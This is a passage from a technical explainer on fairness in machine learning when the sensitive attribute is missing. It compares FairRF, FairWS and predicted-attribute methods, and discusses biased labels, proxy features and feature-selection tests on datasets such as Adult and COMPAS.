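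| Score | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.08 |

The team concludes that FairRF tends to give high weights to features that are strongly correlated with S and weakly correlated with the label. "Duration" in COMPAS fits this description, but "age" in Adult does not. Of the four features in Adult, "age" has the lowest correlation with sex but the highest weight. "Relation" has by far the highest correlation with sex but gets no weight.

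In both datasets, the weight falls as a feature's correlation with the label rises, as the rule predicts. This simpler pattern fits all eight features. If the weights were unrelated to the label, this ordering would appear in both datasets only about once in 300 times. The weights show no such pattern with the correlation with S.

The consequences are most serious in Adult. The linear formula suggests that full penalties on age and work class together would remove about 0.02 of the predictions' covariance with sex, a tenth of the 0.21 correlation between sex and recorded income. A full penalty on "Relation" could remove 0.24. The COMPAS weights are less concerning. "Duration" can contribute only 0.006, but "Decile" also has some weight. Lin and Booth note that the two versions of the risk score carry essentially the same information, so penalising one should also suppress the other.

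These calculations are only a rough guide. The published correlations have no signs, so some of these features might offset the group difference instead of adding to it. The formula describes a linear model, but the experiments used a neural network. The weights also do not explain the main results, which came from different sets of related features. The paper does not give the learned weights for those sets.

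### The case for favouring weak predictors

Zhao and colleagues justify the rule by its effect on accuracy. Features such as "Duration", they write, "have little effect on model accuracy but introduce a lot of bias", so penalising them heavily promotes fairness with little loss of accuracy. A heavy penalty on a strong predictor such as "Relation" would reduce accuracy significantly.

The second point is right for a full penalty on "Relation". In a linear model, it would lower the explained share of the label's variance by 0.41², or 0.17. But the developer could choose a mild penalty. Removing 0.02 of covariance with sex through "Relation" alone would lower the explained share by (0.02/0.58)², or about 0.001. Removing the same amount through full penalties on age and work class would lower it by 0.09² + 0.11², or 0.020, if the two features are uncorrelated. On these figures, penalising the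 features that FairRF chose loses about 17 times as much explained variance for the same reduction in covariance.

The first point is incomplete because a model that hardly uses "Duration" passes on little of that feature's information about race. For small reductions, though, "Duration" is a reasonable choice. Removing 0.006 of covariance through it would mean a loss of 0.0004, compared with 0.0005 through "Score".

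The rule also offers some protection against bad domain knowledge. If a developer mistakenly lists a strong predictor that is unrelated to S, the rule gives it a low weight, so the mistake reduces accuracy only slightly. A developer who knows nothing about S may value this. However, it protects only accuracy, because the rule gives the same low weight to a strong predictor that really is a proxy for S.

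The paper contains hints of this problem. When introducing the penalty, Zhao and colleagues say that features with a higher correlation with S should have larger weights, but the learned weights do not follow this pattern. Based on their sensitivity tests, they also warn that a small β can concentrate the penalty on features less related to S.

### What other teams found when they ran FairRF

Lin and Booth ran FairRF on Adult and COMPAS in 2026, and *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) used the original code and recommended settings with logistic regression:

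| | Adult: accuracy lost (percentage points) | Adult: demographic parity gap | COMPAS: accuracy lost (percentage points) | COMPAS: demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.4 | 0.089 → 0.066 | 2.0 | 0.171 → 0.143 |
| Lin and Booth | 1.0 | 0.089 → 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.171 → 0.135 |
| *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* | 1.3 | 0.171 → 0.162 | 1.2 | 0.285 → 0.289 |

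The rerun by Lin and Booth broadly supports the original results. On Adult, it achieved about 60% of the published reduction in unfairness and lost less than half as much accuracy, as a milder penalty would. On COMPAS, it did better than the original on both measures. Their results for the plain model are identical to the published ones, so the comparison may not be entirely independent.

The other rerun found almost no benefit. The demographic parity gap on Adult fell by only 0.009, and on COMPAS it rose slightly. The equal opportunity gap on Adult fell from 0.088 to 0.063, but the results varied widely between runs. The plain models in this test had much larger gaps than those of Zhao and colleagues, so the two teams may have measured the gaps differently, for instance one from decisions and the other from scores. If so, the result would fit the suspicion that FairRF works partly by moving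 scores closer together. Different data preparation could also be responsible.

*Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) also used the original code but measured the largest difference in accuracy between groups, which FairRF does not target. This difference fell from 7.2 to 2.6 percentage points on COMPAS and rose from 12.1 to 14.5 on a law school dataset. Overall accuracy fell by nearly four points on both. On Adult, neither measure changed by more than half a point.

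The results are too inconsistent for a developer to assume that FairRF will work on a new dataset.

### Inferring the sensitive attribute instead

Zhu and Wang (2022) propose a successor to FairRF, called FairWS, in *Learning Fair Models without Sensitive Attributes*. Wang also co-authored FairRF. Zhu and Wang consider it a strong assumption that some features correlate closely enough with S to stand in for it. FairWS uses related features to estimate S and then penalises the predictions' covariance with the estimate.

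The estimate comes from a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks. One compresses each record into a few hidden numbers, and the other tries to reconstruct the record from them. FairWS divides the hidden numbers into two sets:

- The numbers in *a* should represent the sensitive attribute. They help to reconstruct the related features and the label.
- The numbers in *z* should represent everything else. They help to reconstruct all the features and the label.

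An optional term in the training objective reduces the mutual information between *a* and *z*, so that the two sets don't duplicate each other. After training the autoencoder, the developer trains the classifier with a penalty on the covariance between its predictions and each number in *a*.

With the same three related features on Adult, FairWS did better than FairRF:

| | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap |
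|---|---|---|---|
| FairRF | 83.2% | 0.025 | 0.066 |
| FairWS | 84.2% | 0.024 | 0.054 |
| FairWS with the mutual information term | 83.3% | 0.013 | 0.046 |
| Sex penalised | 84.5% | 0.040 | 0.058 |

Zhu and Wang also penalised the three features directly, without FairRF's learned weights. This left the demographic parity gap at 0.088, almost the same as in the plain model, whereas the similar test with fixed weights in the FairRF paper reduced it to 0.057. The two tests may have used different penalty strengths, but the contrast is another reason not to rely on small differences between the methods.

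FairWS can also use related information that isn't in columns. In one test, the task was to predict whether people were married, the sensitive attribute was age, and the related information was a network linking people with similar purchases and payments. In another, the related information was the text of users' reviews. To apply FairRF, the team had to convert the network and the text into lists of numbers and treat each number as a related feature. FairRF nearly eliminated the gaps, but its accuracy was about 56% in both tests, compared with 73% and 76% for the plain models. FairWS's accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the plain models', but it reduced the gaps much less. In the review data, it reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.391 to 0.247.

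FairWS recovers only part of the available information about the sensitive attribute. When Zhu and Wang sorted the people in Adult into two clusters based on *a*, the clusters matched sex with an AUC of 0.76. Clustering the raw related features gave 0.51, no better than chance, while a classifier trained on people's actual sex reaches 0.93. On COMPAS, Lin and Booth report an AUC of only 0.57 for race.

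In FairWS, only the choice of related features guides the autoencoder towards a particular attribute. In Adult, relationship and marital status could just as easily lead it to estimate whether people are married instead of their sex. That estimate would still match sex fairly well because most of the married people are men. Randomly chosen related features still gave an AUC of 0.67. The autoencoder also uses the label to estimate *a*, so the penalty may suppress useful information about income along with information about sex.

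Even a small sample with known S avoids much of this guesswork. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* trained a classifier to predict sex, using the fifth of the Adult records in which sex was known, then trained the income model on other records with a fairness constraint based on the predicted sex. The demographic parity gap fell from 0.171 to 0.009, almost as low as with people's actual sex (0.005), and accuracy was 82.9% in both cases. FairRF left a gap of 0.162 in the same test. A version of the predicted-sex method that gave more weight to people whose sex was easier to predict had a gap of 0.032 and an accuracy of 84.6%, half a percentage point below the plain model. According to the paper, its method still works when only 5% of the records include the sensitive attribute.

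## When the label itself is biased

FairRF puts the smallest penalties on the features that predict the label best, and the accuracy losses calculated earlier are all measured against the recorded label. Both make sense only if the label measures what the model ought to predict. If the records understate one group's outcomes, a model that matches them closely repeats the mistake. A feature may then look informative partly because the same mistake adds to its correlation with the label.

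### How errors create a label correlation

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and 500 people in each group would do a job well, so their true outcome is positive. The records show a positive outcome for all 500 in the advantaged group but for only 400 of the 500 in the disadvantaged group, because past assessors wrongly rated the other 100 as poor workers.

Now consider a feature that is nothing but group membership. It has no correlation with the true outcome. But the recorded rates are 50% and 40%, so its covariance with the recorded label is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, and its correlation is

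$$\frac{0.025}{0.5\times0.497}=0.10$$

In the Adult data, age and work class have label correlations of about this size, so a rule that spares features because they correlate with the label begins to protect a pure proxy. The protection grows with the bias. If the assessors had misjudged half of the good workers in the disadvantaged group, the proxy's correlation with the label would be 0.26.

### Accuracy against the records and against the truth

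Given only this feature, the most accurate model of the records predicts 0.5 for the advantaged group and 0.4 for the other. A full penalty makes it predict 0.45 for everyone:

| | Mean squared error against the records | Mean squared error against true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.2450 | 0.2550 |
| Full penalty | 0.2475 | 0.2525 |

The developer sees an accuracy cost of 0.0025. Measured against the truth, the penalty is a gain of the same size.

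Most features are not pure proxies, so the general case matters more. For a standardised feature in a linear model, let c be its covariance with the recorded label and t its covariance with the true outcome. A full penalty subtracts c times the feature from the predictions, which changes the mean squared error against the true outcome by

$$2ct-c^2=c\,(2t-c)$$

If c is positive, this is an improvement only when t is less than half of c, meaning that label errors account for more than half of the feature's covariance with the label. In Adult, that seems unlikely for marital status, whose correlation with recorded income is 0.44. A milder penalty that removes only the excess, c − t, always helps, but the developer would have to know t.

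*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) suggests that recognising bias in the ground truth helps resolve the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy. The formula supports this for features whose correlation with the label comes mostly from error in the label. Fully penalising other features still makes predictions of the true outcome worse.

Dropping a feature has a different condition. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that it improves accuracy on the true outcome if, among people who are alike on the other features, the dropped feature correlates with the recorded label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. (They assume that the prediction is linear in that feature.)

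Their example is a model that predicts rearrest in order to estimate future crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest, yet is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest, but in their simulations it made predictions of offending worse whenever the neighbourhood itself had little effect on behaviour.

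### Strong proxies let a model learn the bias

A model can learn a bias against a group only to the extent that group membership can be predicted from its inputs. Ceccon and colleagues tested this on seven datasets, five of tabular data and two of medical images. They changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data and left the test labels unchanged. They measured the proxies' joint strength by the AUC for predicting S from the other features, as in the earlier test on Adult.

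The table shows the equal opportunity gap, averaged over ten training runs, for logistic regression on the tables and neural networks on the images:

| Dataset and sensitive attribute | AUC for predicting S | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| US communities, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
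| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Flipping a fifth of the labels in Adult raised the gap between men and women from 0.08 to 0.21. Removing every woman from the training data had the same effect. On Folktables, a US census dataset whose features reveal little about race, even flipping every positive label raised the gap only from 0.05 to 0.09.

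A short formula explains the pattern. Let f be the share of positive labels flipped and d(x) the probability that someone with features x belongs to the disadvantaged group. If group membership adds nothing to what the features reveal about the true outcome, then

$$P(\text{recorded positive}\mid x)=P(\text{truly positive}\mid x)\times\big[1-f\,d(x)\big]$$

Suppose a man and a woman each have a 70% chance of a positive outcome, but the labels record every woman's positive outcome as negative. With strong proxies for sex, the probability d that a person is a woman, given their features, might be 0.05 for the man and 0.95 for the woman. The model then gives him a score of 0.67 and her a score of 0.04. With weak proxies, d might be 0.5 for both, so both score 0.35 and the usual cut-off of 0.5 rejects them both.

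Weak proxies spread the damage from biased labels across both groups but don't prevent it. On Adult, flipping all the labels cut the share of high-earning women the model correctly identified from 53% to 5%, while the share for men fell only from 61% to 60%. On COMPAS, where a positive label means that the person did not reoffend, the share fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. A support vector machine trained on the same data correctly identified nobody in either group, so it had a perfect equal opportunity gap of zero.

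Ceccon and colleagues also removed features one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with S, and retrained the model after each removal. As the remaining features carried less information about S, flipped labels widened the gap less, especially on Adult. This is good evidence for removing strong proxies when the labels may be biased. But a smaller gap can also mean the harm has spread to the other group, so a developer should check each group's rate separately.

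The flips in these experiments were random, and the original labels in the test data may contain biases of their own. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied a more realistic task. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme and treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. They too added the bias themselves, raising the men's scores and lowering the women's by up to 2.5 points on average.

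One model used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model computes from the text of each application. These predicted gender almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.996), and at the largest bias, practically no women remained among the top 20% of applicants. Another model used only 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant, such as coursework and work experience. These predicted gender poorly (an AUC of 0.617), and changing an applicant's apparent gender had almost no effect on the predicted score. The criteria predicted the biased scores less accurately than the embeddings did, but the original scores more accurately.

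The criteria did not help against every kind of bias. When the team instead simulated scores that favoured economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men, the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew. Degree subject was one of the relevant criteria, so the model could learn the bias from it directly.

### A label that measured the wrong thing

A label can also be biased even when it is recorded accurately. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The program did not use race as an input, and its label was each patient's medical costs in the following year, which insurers record accurately.

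The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to a doctor, less trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

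The researchers then trained new models on three different labels, without race as an input, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predictions:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

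Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the high-risk group. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own national data. When it tried a label that combined health and costs, Black patients' excess of chronic conditions over White patients with the same scores fell by 84%.

A rule that spares features highly correlated with the label would have worked badly here. The inputs included detailed costs from the previous year, which were presumably among the best predictors of the next year's costs. The rule would have left them unpenalised, however much they reflected unequal access to care.

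A penalty on race might have made the bias against Black patients worse. Their scores were slightly higher than White patients' on average (the 52nd percentile against the 50th) because they were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2. Removing the correlation between race and the score would have lowered the scores of Black patients, whose needs the program already underestimated.

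Isley and colleagues found a similar problem in admissions. When they removed the correlation between each feature and gender, their model admitted applicants with lower true scores than one based on relevant criteria did. They suspect that the correction pushed admissions towards demographic parity and ignored real differences in the two groups' qualifications.

### Why the equal opportunity gap inherits the errors

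The demographic parity gap doesn't depend on the label, so label errors can't distort its measurement. The equal opportunity gap is measured only among people whose *recorded* label is positive, so label errors change who is included.

Suppose a model accepts 75 of 100 good workers among men and 60 of 100 among women, a true gap of 0.15. The records wrongly list 20 of these women as poor workers. The measured gap depends on which 20:

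| Good workers missing from the women's records | Women accepted among recorded positives | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20 | 48 of 80 (60%) | 0.15 |
| 20 whom the model rejects | 60 of 80 (75%) | 0 |
| 20 whom the model accepts | 40 of 80 (50%) | 0.25 |

Random label errors leave the measured gap unchanged. But a model trained on the same records learns to reject the kind of women past assessors underrated, so the errors probably fall mostly on women it rejects. The measured gap is then smaller than the true one, and a penalty based on it corrects too little. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives the same warning about hiring models that developers test only against their own biased target.

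*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) measured such an effect in models that outline objects in pictures. In one test on celebrity photographs, corrupting one group's labels more heavily reduced the apparent accuracy gap from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

Lenders have a version of this problem because they never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that if a developer fills in the missing outcomes, the measured acceptance rate among good borrowers equals the true rate multiplied by the ratio of actual to recorded good borrowers. Suppose a group has 50 good borrowers and the lender accepts 30 of them. If the developer counts everyone rejected as a bad borrower, the measured rate is 30 out of 30, or 100%, although the true rate is 60%.

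### When a fairness constraint recovers the truth

If the label errors are random within the disadvantaged group, training with an equal opportunity constraint can produce the best possible classifier for the true outcomes, even using only the biased labels. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove this in *Recovering from Biased Data*.

Suppose 75% of the applicants who look qualified really are, in both groups, but the records wrongly list 40% of the disadvantaged group's good workers as poor. Only 45% of that group's qualified-looking applicants then have a positive label, so a model trained purely for accuracy rejects them all. Under the constraint, rejecting them would mean also rejecting the advantaged group's qualified-looking applicants, 75% of whom have positive labels. That would lose too much accuracy, so the model accepts qualified-looking applicants from both groups, which is the right decision.

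The proof assumes that the groups have the same true rate of positive outcomes and are equally easy to classify. It also requires that the disadvantaged group isn't too large and that the features predict the outcome reasonably well. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate classifier is fair and is robust in a sense the paper defines. Both versions rely on assumptions about the true outcomes that the developer can't confirm from the biased records.

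Demographic parity does not always work in its place. If half of the disadvantaged group's positive cases are missing from the data altogether, a perfect classifier that accepts half of each group in reality would accept only a third of the disadvantaged group in the data, so a demographic parity constraint would rule it out.

### Labels with a good claim to be predicted

A difference between groups is not enough reason to distrust a label. A lender has a legitimate interest in whether borrowers repay, and a missed payment is recorded in an account, whereas a job rating is someone's opinion. If repayment is a sound label, not penalising the features that predict it protects borrowers as well as the lender, since people who receive loans they can't repay end up worse off. The audit of personal loans mentioned at the start could conclude that the model overestimated women's risk only because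 it treated their actual repayments as the truth.

Even repayment calls for care as a label. It is unknown for rejected applicants, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that credit scores predict outcomes related to income, so they carry over inequalities in employment and pay. Their objection concerns the fairness of the circumstances that the label records, so a lender could accept it in full and still regard the label as accurate.

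The same label can be sound for one purpose and biased for another. Predicting medical costs is reasonable for an insurer's budget, and Obermeyer and colleagues grant that the care programme aimed partly to save money. Arrests also measure some crimes better than others. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) cite limited evidence that unequal policing has little effect on arrests for violent crime. The evidence of bias is strong for drug crime. In surveys, white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug crimes.

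### Evidence that can tell the cases apart

High accuracy on the label is no evidence that the label is sound. The health program predicted costs well for both groups, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that costs would have passed a conventional validity check as a label.

Statistics from the dataset alone can't show whether the labels are biased either. In the example at the start of this section, the recorded rates of 50% and 40% would be the same if the disadvantaged group really had a smaller share of good workers. Ceccon and colleagues suggest treating it as a warning sign when a model separates positive from negative cases less well in one group than in the other. In their tests, this gap grew as they flipped more labels, though barely on COMPAS. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups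 that differ.

The best evidence on whether a label is biased is a second measure of the outcome that doesn't share the suspected bias. Diagnoses and laboratory results served as the second measure for medical costs, and surveys do the same for drug arrests. The developer compares people from both groups who are equal on the second measure. If their recorded labels still differ, as medical costs did by $1,801, the label is suspect. If they don't, the case for the label is much stronger. The second measure doesn't have to cover everyone. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared the three health labels using only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and reports that this was enough to identify the least biased one.

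When no second measure exists, a developer can still calculate how much label error would overturn a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues did this for COMPAS, which rated as low risk 48% of the white defendants who were later rearrested. They supposed that a further 12% of all white defendants had reoffended without being caught, which would make the true reoffending rates of Black and white defendants equal. About 39% of white defendants were rearrested, so their bounds imply that COMPAS would have rated between 37% and 60% of white reoffenders as low risk, depending on how it had rated the uncaught ones. For most of the possibilities they considered, the racial disparities in error rates were larger than those in the records.

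## Tests that separate a harmful proxy from an informative feature

Marital status in the Adult dataset correlates about equally with sex and with income, so neither correlation settles whether to penalise it, even for a developer who has checked the label and trusts it. Several tests therefore combine the two relationships. They rest on different ideas of what makes a proxy harmful, and they lead to opposite decisions about features that reveal the sensitive attribute but don't help to predict the label.

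### Differences that a legitimate feature explains

*Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, 2013) divides the gap between two groups into a part that legitimate features explain and a remainder, which it calls illegal discrimination. Working hours are the usual example, as *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) notes. If men work longer hours than women and pay rises with hours, hours explain part of the pay gap.

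An invented university with two departments shows how the division works:

| | Men: applied | Men: admitted | Women: applied | Women: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Department 2 | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Total | 100 | 52 (52%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |

The overall gap is 0.24, but there is no gap within each department. Women do worse overall because most of them apply to the more selective department. Ling, Xu and colleagues (2023) recount a real case from 1973, when Berkeley accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. There too, women had mostly applied to departments with strict admission requirements.

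*Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) gives the formula for the explained part. With e standing for each department in turn and + for admission,

$$D_{\text{explained}}=\sum_{e}\big[P(e\mid\text{men})-P(e\mid\text{women})\big]\times\frac{P(+\mid e,\text{men})+P(+\mid e,\text{women})}{2}$$

Department 1 contributes (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.6 = 0.36 and department 2 contributes (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.2 = −0.12. The total is 0.24, so department explains the whole gap. If department 1 had admitted only 50% of its female applicants, the gap would have been 0.26 and the explained part 0.21, leaving 0.05 as discrimination.

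The formula gives the men's and women's admission rates equal weight within each department. Using each department's overall rate instead would hide some of the discrimination. Most applicants to department 1 are men, so its overall rate is close to the men's rate, and the unexplained part would shrink from 0.05 to 0.03.

In this example, department is an *admissible feature*, meaning that the sensitive attribute may legitimately affect the decision through it. The formula depends on that judgement and cannot be used to test it. In Adult, about 61% of men and 15% of women are married, and 44.5% of married people are high earners, compared with 6.7% of the rest. If marital status counted as admissible, it would explain roughly (0.61 − 0.15) × (0.445 − 0.067) = 0.17 of the 0.20 gap. But *Bias Mitigation Methods* uses the closely related "relationship" feature as its example of one that should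 *not* affect decisions about salaries. The statistical pattern is nearly the same for marital status in Adult as for department at the university, so only a judgement about whether marriage should affect pay can distinguish the two cases.

An admissible feature can itself result from discrimination. If a manager gives the longest shifts to men, working hours will explain the resulting gap in pay, and the test will not detect the discrimination.

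### Who decides what is admissible?

The developer or a domain expert usually decides whether a feature is a harmful proxy or an informative one. Examples include the lenders' green, yellow and red lists and the admissions criteria that Isley and colleagues used in 2026. Some researchers have asked the public instead.

In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues surveyed US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They asked about nine features for predicting reoffending in the COMPAS data and 30 for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police was carrying an illegal weapon. For each feature, 200 people said whether using it was fair, whether it would be fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it made false high-risk ratings more common in one group.

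In the COMPAS data, workers rated the current charge and earlier offences as the fairest features, followed by the juvenile record, and rated age, sex and race as the least fair. Very conservative workers rated features as fairer than very liberal workers did, and the liberal workers lowered their ratings more when a feature increased disparities.

The team then defined the *process fairness* of a model as the share of people who consider every one of its features fair. They trained a classifier on each of the 512 subsets of the nine features to see how much requiring process fairness lowers accuracy. Among the models people would accept, most of the accuracy came from the number of earlier offences. Age was also informative, and adding it raised accuracy sharply, but more than half of the respondents objected to the resulting model.

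On both datasets, models with high process fairness also had similar error rates for white and non-white people. This was partly luck, because the features that people approved of happened to reveal little about race. The team warns that approved features may be correlated with race in other data.

A second survey gives another reason not to use public approval as a test for proxies. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people about ten kinds of question in the COMPAS questionnaire, from current charges to school grades. Most respondents considered five of the ten unfair to use for bail decisions. The researchers proposed eight properties that might explain these judgements, including relevance, reliability, privacy and whether people can choose the feature. In a pilot survey, respondents cited relevance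 in 74% of their explanations.

A simple classifier could predict a person's verdict on a feature from that person's ratings of the eight properties, with more than 85% accuracy. But the two properties that did not contribute significantly were whether the feature causes unequal outcomes and whether group membership causes the feature, which are the two closest to proxy discrimination. People may well approve a relevant feature without considering how much it reveals about race.

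Most disagreements came from different beliefs about facts, such as whether a feature causes crime. People who agreed on the facts mostly reached the same verdict. Better data could settle some of these factual disputes.

### Selecting features once the admissible ones are known

Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, assume that someone has already listed the admissible features, and test which other features a developer can safely add. They call predictions causally fair if changing S, while holding the admissible features fixed, would not change the distribution of the predictions. Their method, SeqSel, has two phases:

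1. Keep every feature that is independent of S once some set of admissible features is known (possibly an empty set).
2. Among the rest, keep every feature that is independent of the label, given the admissible features and those kept in phase one.

SeqSel rejects all other features. For a lender, the requested loan amount might be admissible. If men and women who request the same amount are equally likely to want a long repayment period, phase one keeps the repayment period. A postcode that reveals race and helps predict default would fail both phases.

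A dataset with thousands of features requires thousands of tests, and some features will fail by chance. GrpSel, a faster version of SeqSel, tests many features at once. It keeps the whole batch if it passes; otherwise it splits the batch in half and tests each half, and so on. In a simulation with 1,000 records and 1,000 features, SeqSel wrongly dropped about 47 features that were independent of S, while GrpSel dropped fewer than five.

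The table shows how much S reveals about the label, and about the predictions of a classifier trained on GrpSel's features, among people with the same admissible features. The measure is *conditional mutual information*, which is zero if S reveals nothing more:

| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Admissible features | Label | Predictions | Tests: SeqSel | Tests: GrpSel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
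| Hospital visits, race | Arthritis | 0.015 | 0 | 343 | 247 |
| Hospital visits, race | Arthritis, mental health | 0.014 | 0 | 420 | 390 |
| German credit, age | Account status | 0.018 | 0.002 | 525 | 81 |
| COMPAS, race | Earlier convictions, age, severity of charge | 0.01 | 0 | 257 | 83 |
| Adult, sex | Hours, occupation, age, education | 0.03 | 0.01 | 125 | 23 |

In every row, the predictions depend on S less than the labels do, but in Adult a third of the dependence remains. The measure also ignores any influence that passes through the admissible features, and occupation alone is quite informative about sex. A model can therefore do well in this table and still have a large demographic parity gap. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that on COMPAS the correlation between the admissible features and race affected the classifier's fairness.

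They also compared SeqSel with three simpler methods. Using every feature gave the most accurate and least fair classifier. Using only the admissible features was fair but much less accurate. The third method, which resembles ranking features by their correlation with S, trained a classifier to predict S from all the features and then dropped those it relied on most. This removed some proxies but missed others, and the final classifier was less fair than GrpSel's.

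SeqSel can also miss features that reveal S only in combination. In the earlier coin-flip example, S is 1 exactly when features C and D differ, and each feature alone is independent of S. Phase one therefore keeps both, and the model can recover S exactly. GrpSel would detect that the pair depends on S, but it would then split the pair, test C and D separately and keep both. The proof that the method is safe assumes that such cases don't occur.

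### One score for discrimination and another for accuracy

Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, don't need a list of admissible features. For any set of features F, they define a *discrimination coefficient* as a product of three kinds of information:

$$v^{D}(F)=SI(Y;F,S)\times I(F;S)\times I(F;S\mid Y)$$

The first factor is the information about the label that F and S share, meaning that either could supply it. The second is how much F reveals about S, and the third is how much it reveals about S among people with the same label. If any factor is zero, so is the coefficient. A feature therefore counts as harmless if it is independent of the label, independent of S, or related to S only because the groups have different labels.

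The *accuracy coefficient* is the information about the label that the model would lose without F, given S and all the other features. If two features are identical, each has an accuracy coefficient of zero, because the other can replace it. To correct for this, the team applies the Shapley value to both coefficients, which splits the credit equally between identical features. A feature's final score is its accuracy coefficient minus α times its discrimination coefficient, where the developer chooses α.

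The team calculated both coefficients for 5,334 Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data:

| | Accuracy coefficient (× 10⁻²) | Discrimination coefficient (× 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier offences | 3.61 | 5.05 |
| Length of stay in jail | 1.83 | 2.31 |
| Age | 1.79 | 6.09 |
| Sex | 0.42 | 1.68 |
| Degree of charge | 0.17 | 1.39 |

These coefficients agreed with the team's results from retraining a classifier without one feature at a time. Removing age or earlier offences reduced the difference between the groups' predictions most, and removing sex or the degree of the charge barely affected the error. Calculating the coefficients requires no trained model, so they could save a developer some retraining.

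They don't resolve the conflict between accuracy and fairness, since earlier offences rank first for accuracy and second for discrimination. The choice of α decides what happens to such features, and α has no natural scale. In this table it must be in the thousands to have any effect. At 3,000, age, sex and the degree of the charge all have negative scores. The degree of the charge has the lowest score, even though it has the smallest discrimination coefficient, because it contributes so little to accuracy.

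The coefficient also contradicts the test of explained differences. At the invented university, the three factors for department are 0.044, 0.278 and 0.234 bits, and their product is about 0.003. Khodadadian and colleagues prove that the first factor is as large as it can be when a feature accounts for the entire connection between S and the label, as department does here. This clears the university under the test of explained differences but counts against department under the coefficient. A developer who considers department admissible should therefore not use the coefficient to judge it.

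The third factor assumes the recorded label is unbiased. Even if past assessors were biased, a feature that copies their ratings adds no information about S once the label is known, so its coefficient is zero.

### Proxies that a model actually uses

The developer can run all the tests so far before training a model. Yeom and colleagues instead search a trained model for *proxy use*, meaning a combination of inputs that is strongly associated with S and also influences the predictions. A column that identifies everyone's sex is not proxy use if it doesn't affect the predictions. This makes the test more precise, but the result applies only to that model. The developer has to repeat the test after retraining, because the new model may use the same column.

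The test also leaves open why the model uses the combination. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares the meanings that researchers and lawyers give to "proxy" and breaks them down into several conditions. Four of them are easy to apply to marital status in Adult:

| Condition | Marital status in Adult |
|---|---|
| The feature can help to predict S | Yes: its correlation with sex is 0.43 |
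| The feature influences the predictions | Yes, in any model that predicts income well from it |
| The predictions end up correlated with S | Yes, without a correction |
| The model uses the feature *because* it predicts S | Mostly no |

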